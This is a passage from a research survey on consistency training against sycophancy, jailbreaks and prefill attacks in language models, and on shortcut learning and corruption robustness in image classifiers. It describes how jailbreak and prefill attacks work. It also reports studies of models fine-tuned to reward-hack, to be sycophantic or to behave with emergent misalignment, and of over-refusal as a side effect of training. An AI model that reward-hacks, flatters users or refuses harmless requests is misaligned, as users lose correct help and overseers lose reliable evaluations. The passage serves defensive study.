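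Research on models' internals fits that description. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) attributes the influence of several such cues to a single mechanism that models acquire in pretraining and that later training only adjusts. The paper covers models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and tests this explanation on two held-out cues, the wrong argument and the black squares. After the usual post-training, models followed the four types of cue at rates from 4% to 98%, so susceptibility can vary widely despite a shared mechanism. Shared components, like the attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues identified, would help protection against one cue transfer to others. Gupta and colleagues found that none of their four methods removed the circuit that carries the cue. They studied only two small models, but the result would explain why a cue in an unfamiliar position or form can still influence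 a model.

### Matching answers or matching activations

Bias-augmented consistency training works on the model's output, so it can be called output matching. Irpan and colleagues, at Google, asked whether it would be better to train the model's internal processing instead. Their alternative, activation matching, runs the original model on the clean prompt x and records its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It then trains the model so that its activations on the prompt with the cue, x + d, come close to the recorded ones. The loss is

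‖h(x + d) − h₀(x)‖²,

averaged over all layers and over the words that the two prompts share at the end. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original.

Before training, the researchers tested whether the idea could work by copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read a prompt with a wrong suggestion. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. When they copied only a single layer's activations, it resisted 65% of the time.

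Output matching and activation matching did about equally well on sycophancy across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They differed on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Output matching cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. The table gives averages over two jailbreak tests and over two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

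| Gemini 2.5 Flash after training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output matching made attacks succeed less often, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the model probably learned in part to refuse anything that resembles an attack. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix this. These results also provide little evidence about transfer. The researchers tested on a mix of new jailbreaks and ones from the training set, and did not report the results separately. They also trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks in separate runs, and did not test whether training against one reduced the other.

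A later variation keeps the output as the target but changes who writes it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on a fixed set of saved responses tends to memorize their surface form. In their method, the model responds to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores the response word by word. For each word y, training reduces the gap

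log p(y | x + d) − log p₀(y | x),

where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the word, p₀ is the frozen copy's probability, and both take the preceding words of the response into account. The model therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

On average across three models, wrong suggestions from users determined 15.4% of answers before training, 11.2% after output matching and 8.1% after on-policy training. On-policy training also did less damage to general ability. Output matching against jailbreaks reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on three general tests, while on-policy training preserved much more of the model's ability.

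The sycophancy figures are first-level results because the questions were new but the cue was the same. The jailbreak test was more demanding because Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, so the attacks could adapt to the defense. The attacker succeeded almost every time against undefended models and almost never after on-policy training. For output matching, the detailed results show attack success rates of 12% and 4% on two Qwen3 models, while the abstract implies an average of 13% and the introduction gives 87%, apparently by mistaking successful defenses for successful attacks. An adaptive attacker will find wordings the developers did not think of, but they are all still jailbreaks.

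In the paper's only test across subject areas, the researchers trained models to bring up safety facts unprompted, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler, and tested them on facts from other areas of life. On-policy training beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. This shows that the method can generalize across topics, but the test involved adding relevant information rather than ignoring irrelevant text.

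### From one kind of failure to another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested for transfer between failures far less alike than two exam hints. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy, jailbreaks or "frustration" and tested each copy on all three. In the frustration test, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, and another model rates from 0 to 10 how distressed the responses sound. A fourth test used prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply to make it continue with a harmful answer. Lower scores are better on every test. The sycophancy column shows harm relative to the untrained model, and the prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance.

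| Trained against | Sycophancy | Harmful requests answered | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (a form of activation matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (output matching) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (output matching) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. In both sycophancy and jailbreaks, a confident but misleading context pushes the model toward the wrong response, and the correction is to hold firm. That would explain why training on jailbreaks alone cut sycophancy to 0.42. The model trained on frustration learned to stay calm and keep engaging. This is the right response when a user keeps rejecting its answers, but the wrong one when someone asks for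 help with something dangerous, which would explain the rise from 0.49 to 0.87.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper reports the numbers behind it inconsistently. The main results give 0.49 and 0.87 as the share of harmful requests that the model answers, whereas the appendix gives them as the share it refuses. The appendix is more likely to be correct, since it compares six models on this measure and discusses each one. If so, the training for calm made the model safer, and the paper's most striking example of negative transfer is actually positive transfer. A control model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions refused 65% of the requests, so general fine-tuning accounts for about 40% of the gain in refusals.

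The rise in frustration to 5.91 after sycophancy training is also weak evidence of a conflict between the two aims. All three forms of activation matching raised frustration, to between 5.31 and 6.11, even when trained on frustration data, so the method itself seems to cause the rise. Activation matching needs a clean counterpart for the text it compares, and 20 turns of rejection have none. For prefill attacks, the appendix reports a baseline of 0.52 for a Llama model but only 0.36 for this Gemma model, on a different set of prompts. If the 0.52 in the table is Llama's figure, the apparent transfer to prefill attacks mostly disappears.

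The most interesting result is that sycophancy fell after jailbreak training even though the jailbreak rate was essentially unchanged, at 0.51 compared with 0.49. The model can't have become less sycophantic by applying a resistance to jailbreaks that it had not acquired, so the transfer ratio is meaningless here. Something in the training data reduced sycophancy, but without a control for this run, we can't tell whether the jailbreaks contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning can have such effects. In the frustration experiment, the model resisted wrong suggestions in 65.0% of cases before training, 70.8% after the training for calm and 74.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The last figure is higher partly because the model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions more often gave an answer in a readable format.

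The side effects of training for calm are better evidence for the idea of a shared correction. This training made the wrong-argument cue 14.4 percentage points more harmful, which the researchers attribute to the model's new habit of engaging politely with any framing. It also changed how the model reacted to biographical facts about figures such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, which can lead a model to answer as if it were that person. The average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. Gautam and colleagues think that the model took facts placed after the question as an instruction to play a role, and complied because it had learned to cooperate. Testing only one order would have shown either clear positive transfer or clear negative transfer.

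Training directly against this kind of role adoption generalized well within the category. The researchers used output matching to train the model on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler, then tested it on 43 other real and fictional people. When shown the largest number of facts, the model took on the identity of harmful figures in 93% of cases before training and in none afterward. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had learned a rule about biographical context rather than about dictators. But no consistency method protected reliably against facts that came after the question.

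### What the training changes inside a model

Gautam and colleagues also compared how each method changed the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. For each method, they averaged the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations over 300 exam questions with wrong suggestions. This average gives the direction in which training moved the activations. The directions for the three forms of activation matching were similar in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Ordinary fine-tuning did not produce this shared direction. Output matching moved the activations in an unrelated direction in the middle layers and in a partly opposite one in later layers.

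The change from activation matching was also concentrated. The researchers looked at questions that the untrained model got wrong because of the suggestion but the trained model got right. Copying a single layer's activations from the trained model into the untrained one corrected 78% of the untrained model's answers to these questions.

This experiment compares training methods on one cue, but testing transfer requires trying one method on many cues. The direction for output matching is also hard to interpret, because output matching barely changed the harm from wrong suggestions on this model, which was 0.520 before training and 0.524 after. Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues obtained large reductions with the same basic method, so the details of training, such as the learning rate and how many of the model's weights it adjusts, can matter as much as the choice between matching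 outputs and matching activations.

### Consistency with a bad answer

Every method described so far uses the model's behavior without the cue as the standard. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose extending this principle well beyond cues. Developers would define a function φ that takes several related inputs and the model's responses to them, and returns 0 if the responses fit together and −1 if they don't. Training would maximize the average of φ along with an ordinary objective, which keeps the model from satisfying φ by giving the same answer to every input. For sycophancy, φ requires the response to stay the same whatever preference the user states. Other choices of φ cover rewordings, or facts that logically depend on each other.

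Such an objective could cover the reworded questions that Chua and colleagues' model failed on. But someone still has to specify which inputs count as related, so the objective leaves out distractors nobody anticipated. The clean responses also have to be good. Irpan and colleagues kept only training prompts on which the model already behaved safely without the jailbreak, because otherwise they might have trained it to be consistently unsafe.

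In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training on models that already misbehaved. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models had learned reward hacking, which means meeting a task's literal requirements while defeating its purpose, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as reckless financial advice leads to bad behavior in general. The rest were sycophantic or relied on a shortcut. The table shows the average change in the misbehavior rate, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

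| Misbehavior | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation matching, which had worked against sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' models, reduced it in only 2 of these 20 runs. Output matching reduced it in 7, which is compatible with chance. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started from models that mostly responded well to clean prompts. Their own models were already so sycophantic that even the responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic, and training spread the problem. Their published example doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion for the model to agree with.

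The other five methods have the model produce its own training labels, for instance by writing several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. Africa and Mani prove that keeping the best of k responses increases misalignment if η rises with s, and reduces it if η falls with s. In the first case, the increase gets larger as k grows. In their data η was nearly flat, so selection should have made little difference. Yet the rate of reward hacking changed a lot, even when k was 1, which involves no selection. They conclude that most of the change came from training the models on their own outputs.

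Sycophancy behaved differently. Training on a single unselected response left sycophancy about the same (−0.7 points), whereas a method in which the model revises its own draft raised it by 7.8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and retraining easily disrupts it, while sycophancy is a stable habit of praise and agreement that each round of self-training reinforces. They found that responses from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

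This danger is probably smaller for most deployed models than the headline figures suggest. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. It also raised the faulty models' average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

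The models that relied on a shortcut gave the least clear result. They had learned to rate restaurants from reviews in which those mentioning "ambiance" always had middling to good scores, and the researchers reversed this link in the test. Output matching made these models less dependent on the word in 14 of 20 runs and activation matching did so in 6 of 20, but neither result is distinguishable from chance.

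## Why can removing one shortcut make a model lean harder on another?

Image classifiers often use several shortcuts at once, and when one misleads, the others can still produce the right answer. If training removes one shortcut, the model can no longer use it to correct for the others, so it can start to fail on images it used to get right. Researchers call this the whac-a-mole effect. Training on an incomplete list of distractors can therefore create new errors, but if the list is long enough, the model resists even a shortcut it wasn't trained to ignore.

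### Why networks take shortcuts

By 2020, researchers had collected many examples of shortcut learning. One network recognized cows on grassland but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues argue that such failures all happen because training rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training data, whether or not it defines them. More data alone doesn't solve the problem, because most photographs of cows show them on grass.

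One reason networks prefer shortcuts is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this on artificial data whose features could be ranked by simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. Shuffling only the digits among the test images reduced performance to chance, while shuffling only the photographs made almost no difference, so the network was using the digit alone.

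In another of their datasets, the simplest feature was less reliable than the complex ones, but the networks still used only that feature. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks fixed this. These datasets are deliberately extreme, since real shortcuts rarely predict the label perfectly. A second reason applies more widely. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models favor a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the shortcut.

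### Two shortcuts in one picture

Most early studies of shortcuts used datasets with only one shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset with two, called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to the car's right. The task is to tell city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). In the training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two matches are independent, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the images.

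A network with standard training scored 97.6% on images in these proportions, but only about 28% when both shortcuts were misleading. The researchers then tried methods that use labels for the background or object in each image. The table shows one of them, group DRO, which gives more training weight to the groups of images the model does worst on. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the first.

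| Training | Accuracy in training proportions | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Three other methods that use labels showed the same pattern. Across all four, training with background labels alone raised the loss caused by a misleading object from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. Training with object labels alone raised the loss caused by a misleading background from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2.

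Some methods infer the shortcuts from a model early in its training instead of using labels. Li and colleagues found that the shortcut these methods correct can depend on how long that model has trained. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When one such method, EIIL, used the model from the first pass, it reduced the loss from a misleading background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a misleading object to 24.7. With the model from the second pass, the loss was 21.5 points for the background and 6.8 for the object.

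The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Many training images of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark, which networks learn to associate with cartons. When the researchers put a transparent watermark on every test image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the network's last layer on images with altered textures. The loss of accuracy from unfamiliar textures fell from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. They suggest that the watermark stays visible, or stands out more, once the textures change. However, ImageNet's test images include only 50 cartons, so the six-point rise is three images. Over all 1,000 classes, the loss from the watermark hardly changed (25.4 to 25.9 points).

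Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method requires knowing the types of shortcut in advance, so it avoids the whac-a-mole effect by covering all of them.

### Adding up the evidence from each feature

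Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect, and Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, provides one that is simple enough to work through by hand. Each image has a core feature, such as the bird itself, and several shortcuts, such as the background, and each of these points to one of two classes. If a feature points to the right class with probability p in the training data, a logistic regression with unlimited data gives it the weight

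w = log(p / (1 − p)),

provided that the features err independently. A feature that is right half the time therefore has a weight of log 1 = 0. Training on edited images uses this fact. If an editor replaces the backgrounds at random, the background is right only half the time, and its weight falls to zero. The other weights stay the same.

The model then adds up the weights of the features that are left. When the core feature points to the right class, the total is

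core weight + weights of the uncovered shortcuts that point to the right class − weights of the uncovered shortcuts that mislead,

and the model answers correctly if and only if this total is above zero.

Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time, shortcuts A and B are each right 90% of the time, and shortcut C is right 80% of the time. Their weights are 2.94, 2.20, 2.20 and 1.39. The table gives the total for several cases in which the core feature points to the right class.

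| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing covered | A covered | A and B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.73 | 6.53 | 4.33 |
| C | 5.95 | 3.76 | 1.56 |
| A and B | −0.06 | 2.13 | 4.33 |
| B and C | 1.56 | −0.64 | 1.56 |
| A, B and C | −2.84 | −0.64 | 1.56 |

The fourth row shows the whac-a-mole effect. When B and C mislead and nothing is covered, the total is 2.94 + 2.20 − 2.20 − 1.39 = 1.56, so the answer is right. Covering A subtracts its 2.20 and makes the answer wrong. The network fails because it has lost a shortcut that happened to point to the right class. The weights of B and C haven't changed, so in this model the network doesn't rely on them more in absolute terms. In general, covering a shortcut breaks a case if the shortcut pointed to the right class and the total was positive but no larger than the shortcut's weight.

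The worst case, in which all three shortcuts mislead, still improves, with the total rising from −2.84 to −0.64 and then to 1.56. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the subgroup of test cases where the model does worst) never falls as coverage grows. Li and colleagues' results from three years earlier are consistent with this. In all eight of their runs with labels for only one shortcut, accuracy fell on one kind of image, but the lowest accuracy among the kinds they tested rose. For group DRO with background labels, it rose from about 29% to 40%.

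With A and B covered, the core feature outweighs C, and every answer in the table is right. But the model has learned nothing about C, whose weight is still 1.39. An experimenter who covered A and B and then tested images on which all three shortcuts mislead would see every error disappear, and might conclude that the model now ignores irrelevant features in general. To succeed on a held-out category, though, the model only needs a core feature that outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts together. Measuring the model's score as well as its answer would show that it still relies on C, because reversing C changes the score by 2.77.

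Covering shortcuts also lowers ordinary accuracy. The core feature points to the wrong answer in 5% of cases, and the model often gets these right by using the shortcuts. On new data with the same proportions as the training data, the model in the example is right 98.1% of the time with nothing covered, 96.7% with A covered and 95.0% with A and B covered. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would conclude that each step made the model slightly worse.

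The rule is less accurate when its assumptions don't hold. In simulations that edited every training example, its predictions differed from the fitted model in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons. When Alavi edited only half of the examples, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Lost support also can't explain every case of negative transfer. Training Gemma to ignore a user's suggestion made wrong arguments more persuasive, but the prompts with arguments contained no suggestion that could have countered the argument.

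### Tests on deep networks

Alavi tested the rule on a deep network trained to tell cats from dogs. Each photograph had four artificial shortcuts: a colored patch in one corner, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts and tested them with every combination of misleading shortcuts. With none covered, the network classified 99.2% of ordinary images correctly, but none in the worst group. With all four covered, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% this network can reach using the animals alone.

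Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right class and an uncovered shortcut still pointed to a wrong one.

On images where every misleading shortcut was already covered, covering another lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was covered. The prediction had been that this would do no harm, since the remaining shortcuts all pointed to the right class. Alavi attributes the loss to images on which the network misjudged the animal but had still answered correctly because of the remaining shortcuts. The prediction had assumed that the core feature always points to the right class, but it does so only 73% of the time.

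The clearest test of transfer added four shortcuts to the original four. The new ones were a second corner patch, a small central symbol, a stripe and a checkerboard texture. Alavi covered the original four and tested images on which only new shortcuts were misleading. Average accuracy on these images fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of misleading new shortcuts and improved for none. This is strongly negative transfer in the terms used earlier, because the harm from the held-out categories rose from about 10 points to about 52.

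The 47.3% score is close to the 46.7% that a network would average if it ignored the animal and followed the majority of the four uncovered shortcuts. Of the 15 combinations, four have one misleading shortcut, six have two, and five have three or four. Such a network would get the first four right, half of the six ties right, and the last five wrong.

Alavi concludes that the result rules out transfer to uncovered shortcuts. That holds for this network, but the design made any other outcome unlikely. By the formula above, a core feature that is right 73% of the time has a weight of about 1.0, compared with 2.94 for each shortcut. With four of the eight shortcuts covered, the core feature is still far too weak to decide the answer. The experiment shows that learning to ignore some shortcuts doesn't teach a model to ignore shortcuts in general, but it provides little evidence about models that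 have learned the task well.

The same experiment exposed a problem with measuring a shortcut's harm by counting wrong answers. With eight shortcuts pointing the same way, randomizing any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the network's predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. Searching for shortcuts by counting changed predictions found none in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's score found all eight in every run.

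### Photographs of birds and pairs of sentences

The losses were much smaller in a more realistic test with bird photographs. Alavi pasted landbirds and waterbirds onto land and water scenes, and the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. The second shortcut was a stock-photo watermark that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network had already been trained to recognize objects on ImageNet.

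Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with nothing covered to 85.8% with the watermark covered, 93.4% with the background covered and 98.2% with both covered. Covering just one therefore lowered accuracy by at most 6 points on one group and raised worst-group accuracy by at least 19 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of image appears in use. In the training proportions, the watermark alone is misleading in 9.5% of images, and both are misleading in 0.5%.

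Training against both shortcuts at once also works on UrbanCars. In Alavi's version of the test, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% after standard training and 94.1% after training that randomized both the background and the object. With the randomized training, neither shortcut alone lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points.

There is less evidence about text. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning (2024)* lists how several shortcuts interact in language models as an open problem. *MiMu (2025)*, which proposes a method against multiple shortcuts in transformers, speculates that a weak shortcut can reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but does not explain the interaction.

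In one experiment on language, Alavi tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to predict yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words, and a test called HANS includes pairs for which this is wrong. Standard training scored 59.0% on HANS. Training on 12 kinds of automatic rewriting, such as changing names, adding a distractor or altering the style, raised the score to 64.7%. The rewrites seldom produced the kind of pair on which the shortcut fails, so the gain is weak evidence of positive transfer. A method designed with knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut scored 69.8%.

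In a related run that added rewriting types in stages, the first type lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, but the score rose to 62.3% with six types. Alavi describes the initial drop as a whac-a-mole step. The later rise may come more from longer training than from wider coverage, because using all 12 types from the start gave only 59.4% after 4,000 training steps, compared with 63.3% to 64.7% after 12,000.

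### Remedies that weaken the core feature

Editing images is only safe if the edits leave the label true. Suppose an automatic editor is supposed to change the background but sometimes turns a landbird into a waterbird, and the image keeps its old label. The training then teaches the model to disregard the bird. If a share δ of the edits goes wrong in this way, the reliability of the core feature in the worked example falls from 0.95 to

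0.95(1 − δ) + 0.05δ.

Covering more shortcuts leaves more room for bad edits. With A and B covered, the core feature outweighs C as long as its reliability is above 80%, which holds if fewer than one in six edits are bad. With all three covered, the model can tolerate any share of bad edits below half.

Alavi deliberately introduced bad edits in the bird photographs. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits bad reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With full coverage, the model tolerated more bad edits. The theory had predicted higher limits than the results showed: up to 10% bad edits with only the background covered, and 50% with full coverage. Correcting for one class making up only 21% of the images lowered these limits to 3% and 21%, which match the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing them.

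Rewarding the model for giving the same output before and after an edit made bad edits more harmful. When 10% of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with this reward and 96.9% without it. Training a language model to give the same answer with and without a user's hint carries a similar risk when the hint is genuine evidence.

Edits can also fail by changing too little. The image generators Alavi used to make edits altered the main object in at most 0.3% of the edited training images, but only 14% to 43% of accepted test edits changed the type of background. On the standard version of the bird dataset, generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact edits brought it to 94.0%. So a shortcut can be on the list and still be largely uncovered. Any guarantee Alavi's method gives about a model's errors also covers only the edits on that list.

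Other methods penalize large weights, so they need no list of shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyzes such penalties in linear models where some relevant features are known and others are mixed in with shortcuts. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) favors solutions that use few features, so if a shortcut and a relevant feature are perfectly correlated, the model may keep the shortcut and drop the relevant feature. A penalty on the squared weights (L2) also shrinks the weights of relevant features that nobody has identified.

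An L2 penalty can increase a shortcut's weight, although Hong and colleagues also state that it can only reduce it. Suppose the answer depends only on a feature u, and a shortcut s is correlated with u. With enough data, a fit without the penalty gives s a weight of zero. The L2 penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over both features, so adding it gives s a positive weight and makes the model rely on the shortcut.

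### Networks that already represent the core feature

A network can rely on a shortcut even when it has learned the core feature well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds when the background matched the bird in 95% of the images. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network that had never seen a mismatched background, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognize the birds almost as well, but their last layers gave the background too much weight. The network's score for an image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which supports the additive rule.

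This suggests a remedy called deep feature reweighting, which takes little compute. It retrains only the last layer of the network, using a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background is equally common.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used the images that Shah and colleagues had made by placing digits above photographs. They confirmed that when the digit predicts the label perfectly in training, the network relies on it and scores 0% in the worst group. But when the digit was right only 95% or 99% of the time in training, a simple classifier could accurately predict the class of the photograph from the network's internal features. When the digit was always right, this was still often possible if the lower image was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less of the information survived if it was a car or a truck. A network can therefore learn a complex feature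 even when its answers rely completely on a simple one.

Alavi's experiments show how much this depends on what the network has already learned. On the bird photographs, retraining only the last layer on edited images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On the cats and dogs with four shortcuts, it reached only 19.0%, compared with about 71% for full retraining. The bird network had already learned about objects from ImageNet, while the cat and dog network started from scratch and never formed a usable representation of the animals. This probably also explains why partial coverage did so little damage on the birds. A strong core feature can outweigh more uncovered shortcuts, so a model that has already learned good features for its task needs less complete coverage.

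Retraining the last layer still requires knowing the shortcuts, however. When Li and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in UrbanCars but not the objects, the accuracy drop from a misleading background shrank only from 14.6 to 9.8 points, and the drop from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 13.6. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They report that it can improve accuracy in the worst groups, but the retrained models remain susceptible to shortcuts.

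## Does training against one kind of corruption or attack protect against another?

Training an image classifier against one kind of corruption or attack usually protects it against similar kinds. It does much less against different kinds and sometimes makes them more harmful. The evidence is better than for irrelevant text because researchers who study damaged and attacked images often leave whole categories out of training. A 2026 experiment on language models shows that protection depends heavily on which attacks the developers train against.

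### Noise that looks alike to people but not to networks

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with image classifiers on twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Three well-known networks, trained on ordinary photographs, did about as well as people when only the colors changed, but worse on every other distortion.

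The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each far outperformed the human viewers on the distortion it was trained on. On the other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. The most surprising failure involved uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. People find the two hard to tell apart, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

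Adding more distortions to the training barely helped. Two more networks trained on eight conditions, leaving out only one of the two kinds of noise. They did well on all eight but recognized only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise, compared with about 6% by chance and more than 70% for a specialist. Some networks trained on pairs of distortions did improve on distortions they had not seen, but they had trained for twice as long as the specialists, and longer training also helped when the distortion stayed the same.

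People had never seen many of these distortions either, so broad robustness is possible in principle. The experiment also shows that human judgments of similarity can mislead. An experimenter might treat the two kinds of noise as one category and call this a test of the first or second level, even though they were different categories for the network.

### Similarity as the network measures it

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity by how a network represents images. They studied data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of images to the training data. In one experiment, networks trained on shifted, rotated and stretched copies became much better at recognizing images with motion blur, although no training image had been blurred. Networks trained on color changes did not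 improve. The augmentation method overlays several altered copies of an image, and slightly shifted copies look like blur when overlaid.

To generalize from this example, they took a network with ordinary training and recorded how an alteration t changes the activations in its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. Call this average change f(t). The distance between an augmentation scheme and a test corruption is then

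min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

where a ranges over 100,000 alterations sampled from the scheme and f̄ is the corruption's average position. They trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations and tested them on 15 standard corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes with an alteration close to the corruption tended to produce fewer errors.

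The measure uses the nearest alteration rather than the average because even a few close training examples can help a lot. When training mixed motion blur with impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, errors on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it.

If closeness explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that are far from the usual ones. The standard benchmark at the time, ImageNet-C, contains the 15 corruptions. Developers did not train on these exact corruptions but could still train on similar ones. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and chose ten that were far from the standard set. They adjusted the strengths of these ten so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on them as on the standard set. The transfer ratio in the table treats the standard corruptions as the trained category.

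| Training | Error, standard corruptions (%) | Error, dissimilar corruptions (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.65 |
| AugMix (overlaid altered copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 0.60 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 0.55 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images redrawn in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 0.34 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 0.13 |

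Every augmentation method in the study had more errors on the dissimilar corruptions. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent increase in errors, so the dissimilar corruptions were not simply harder.

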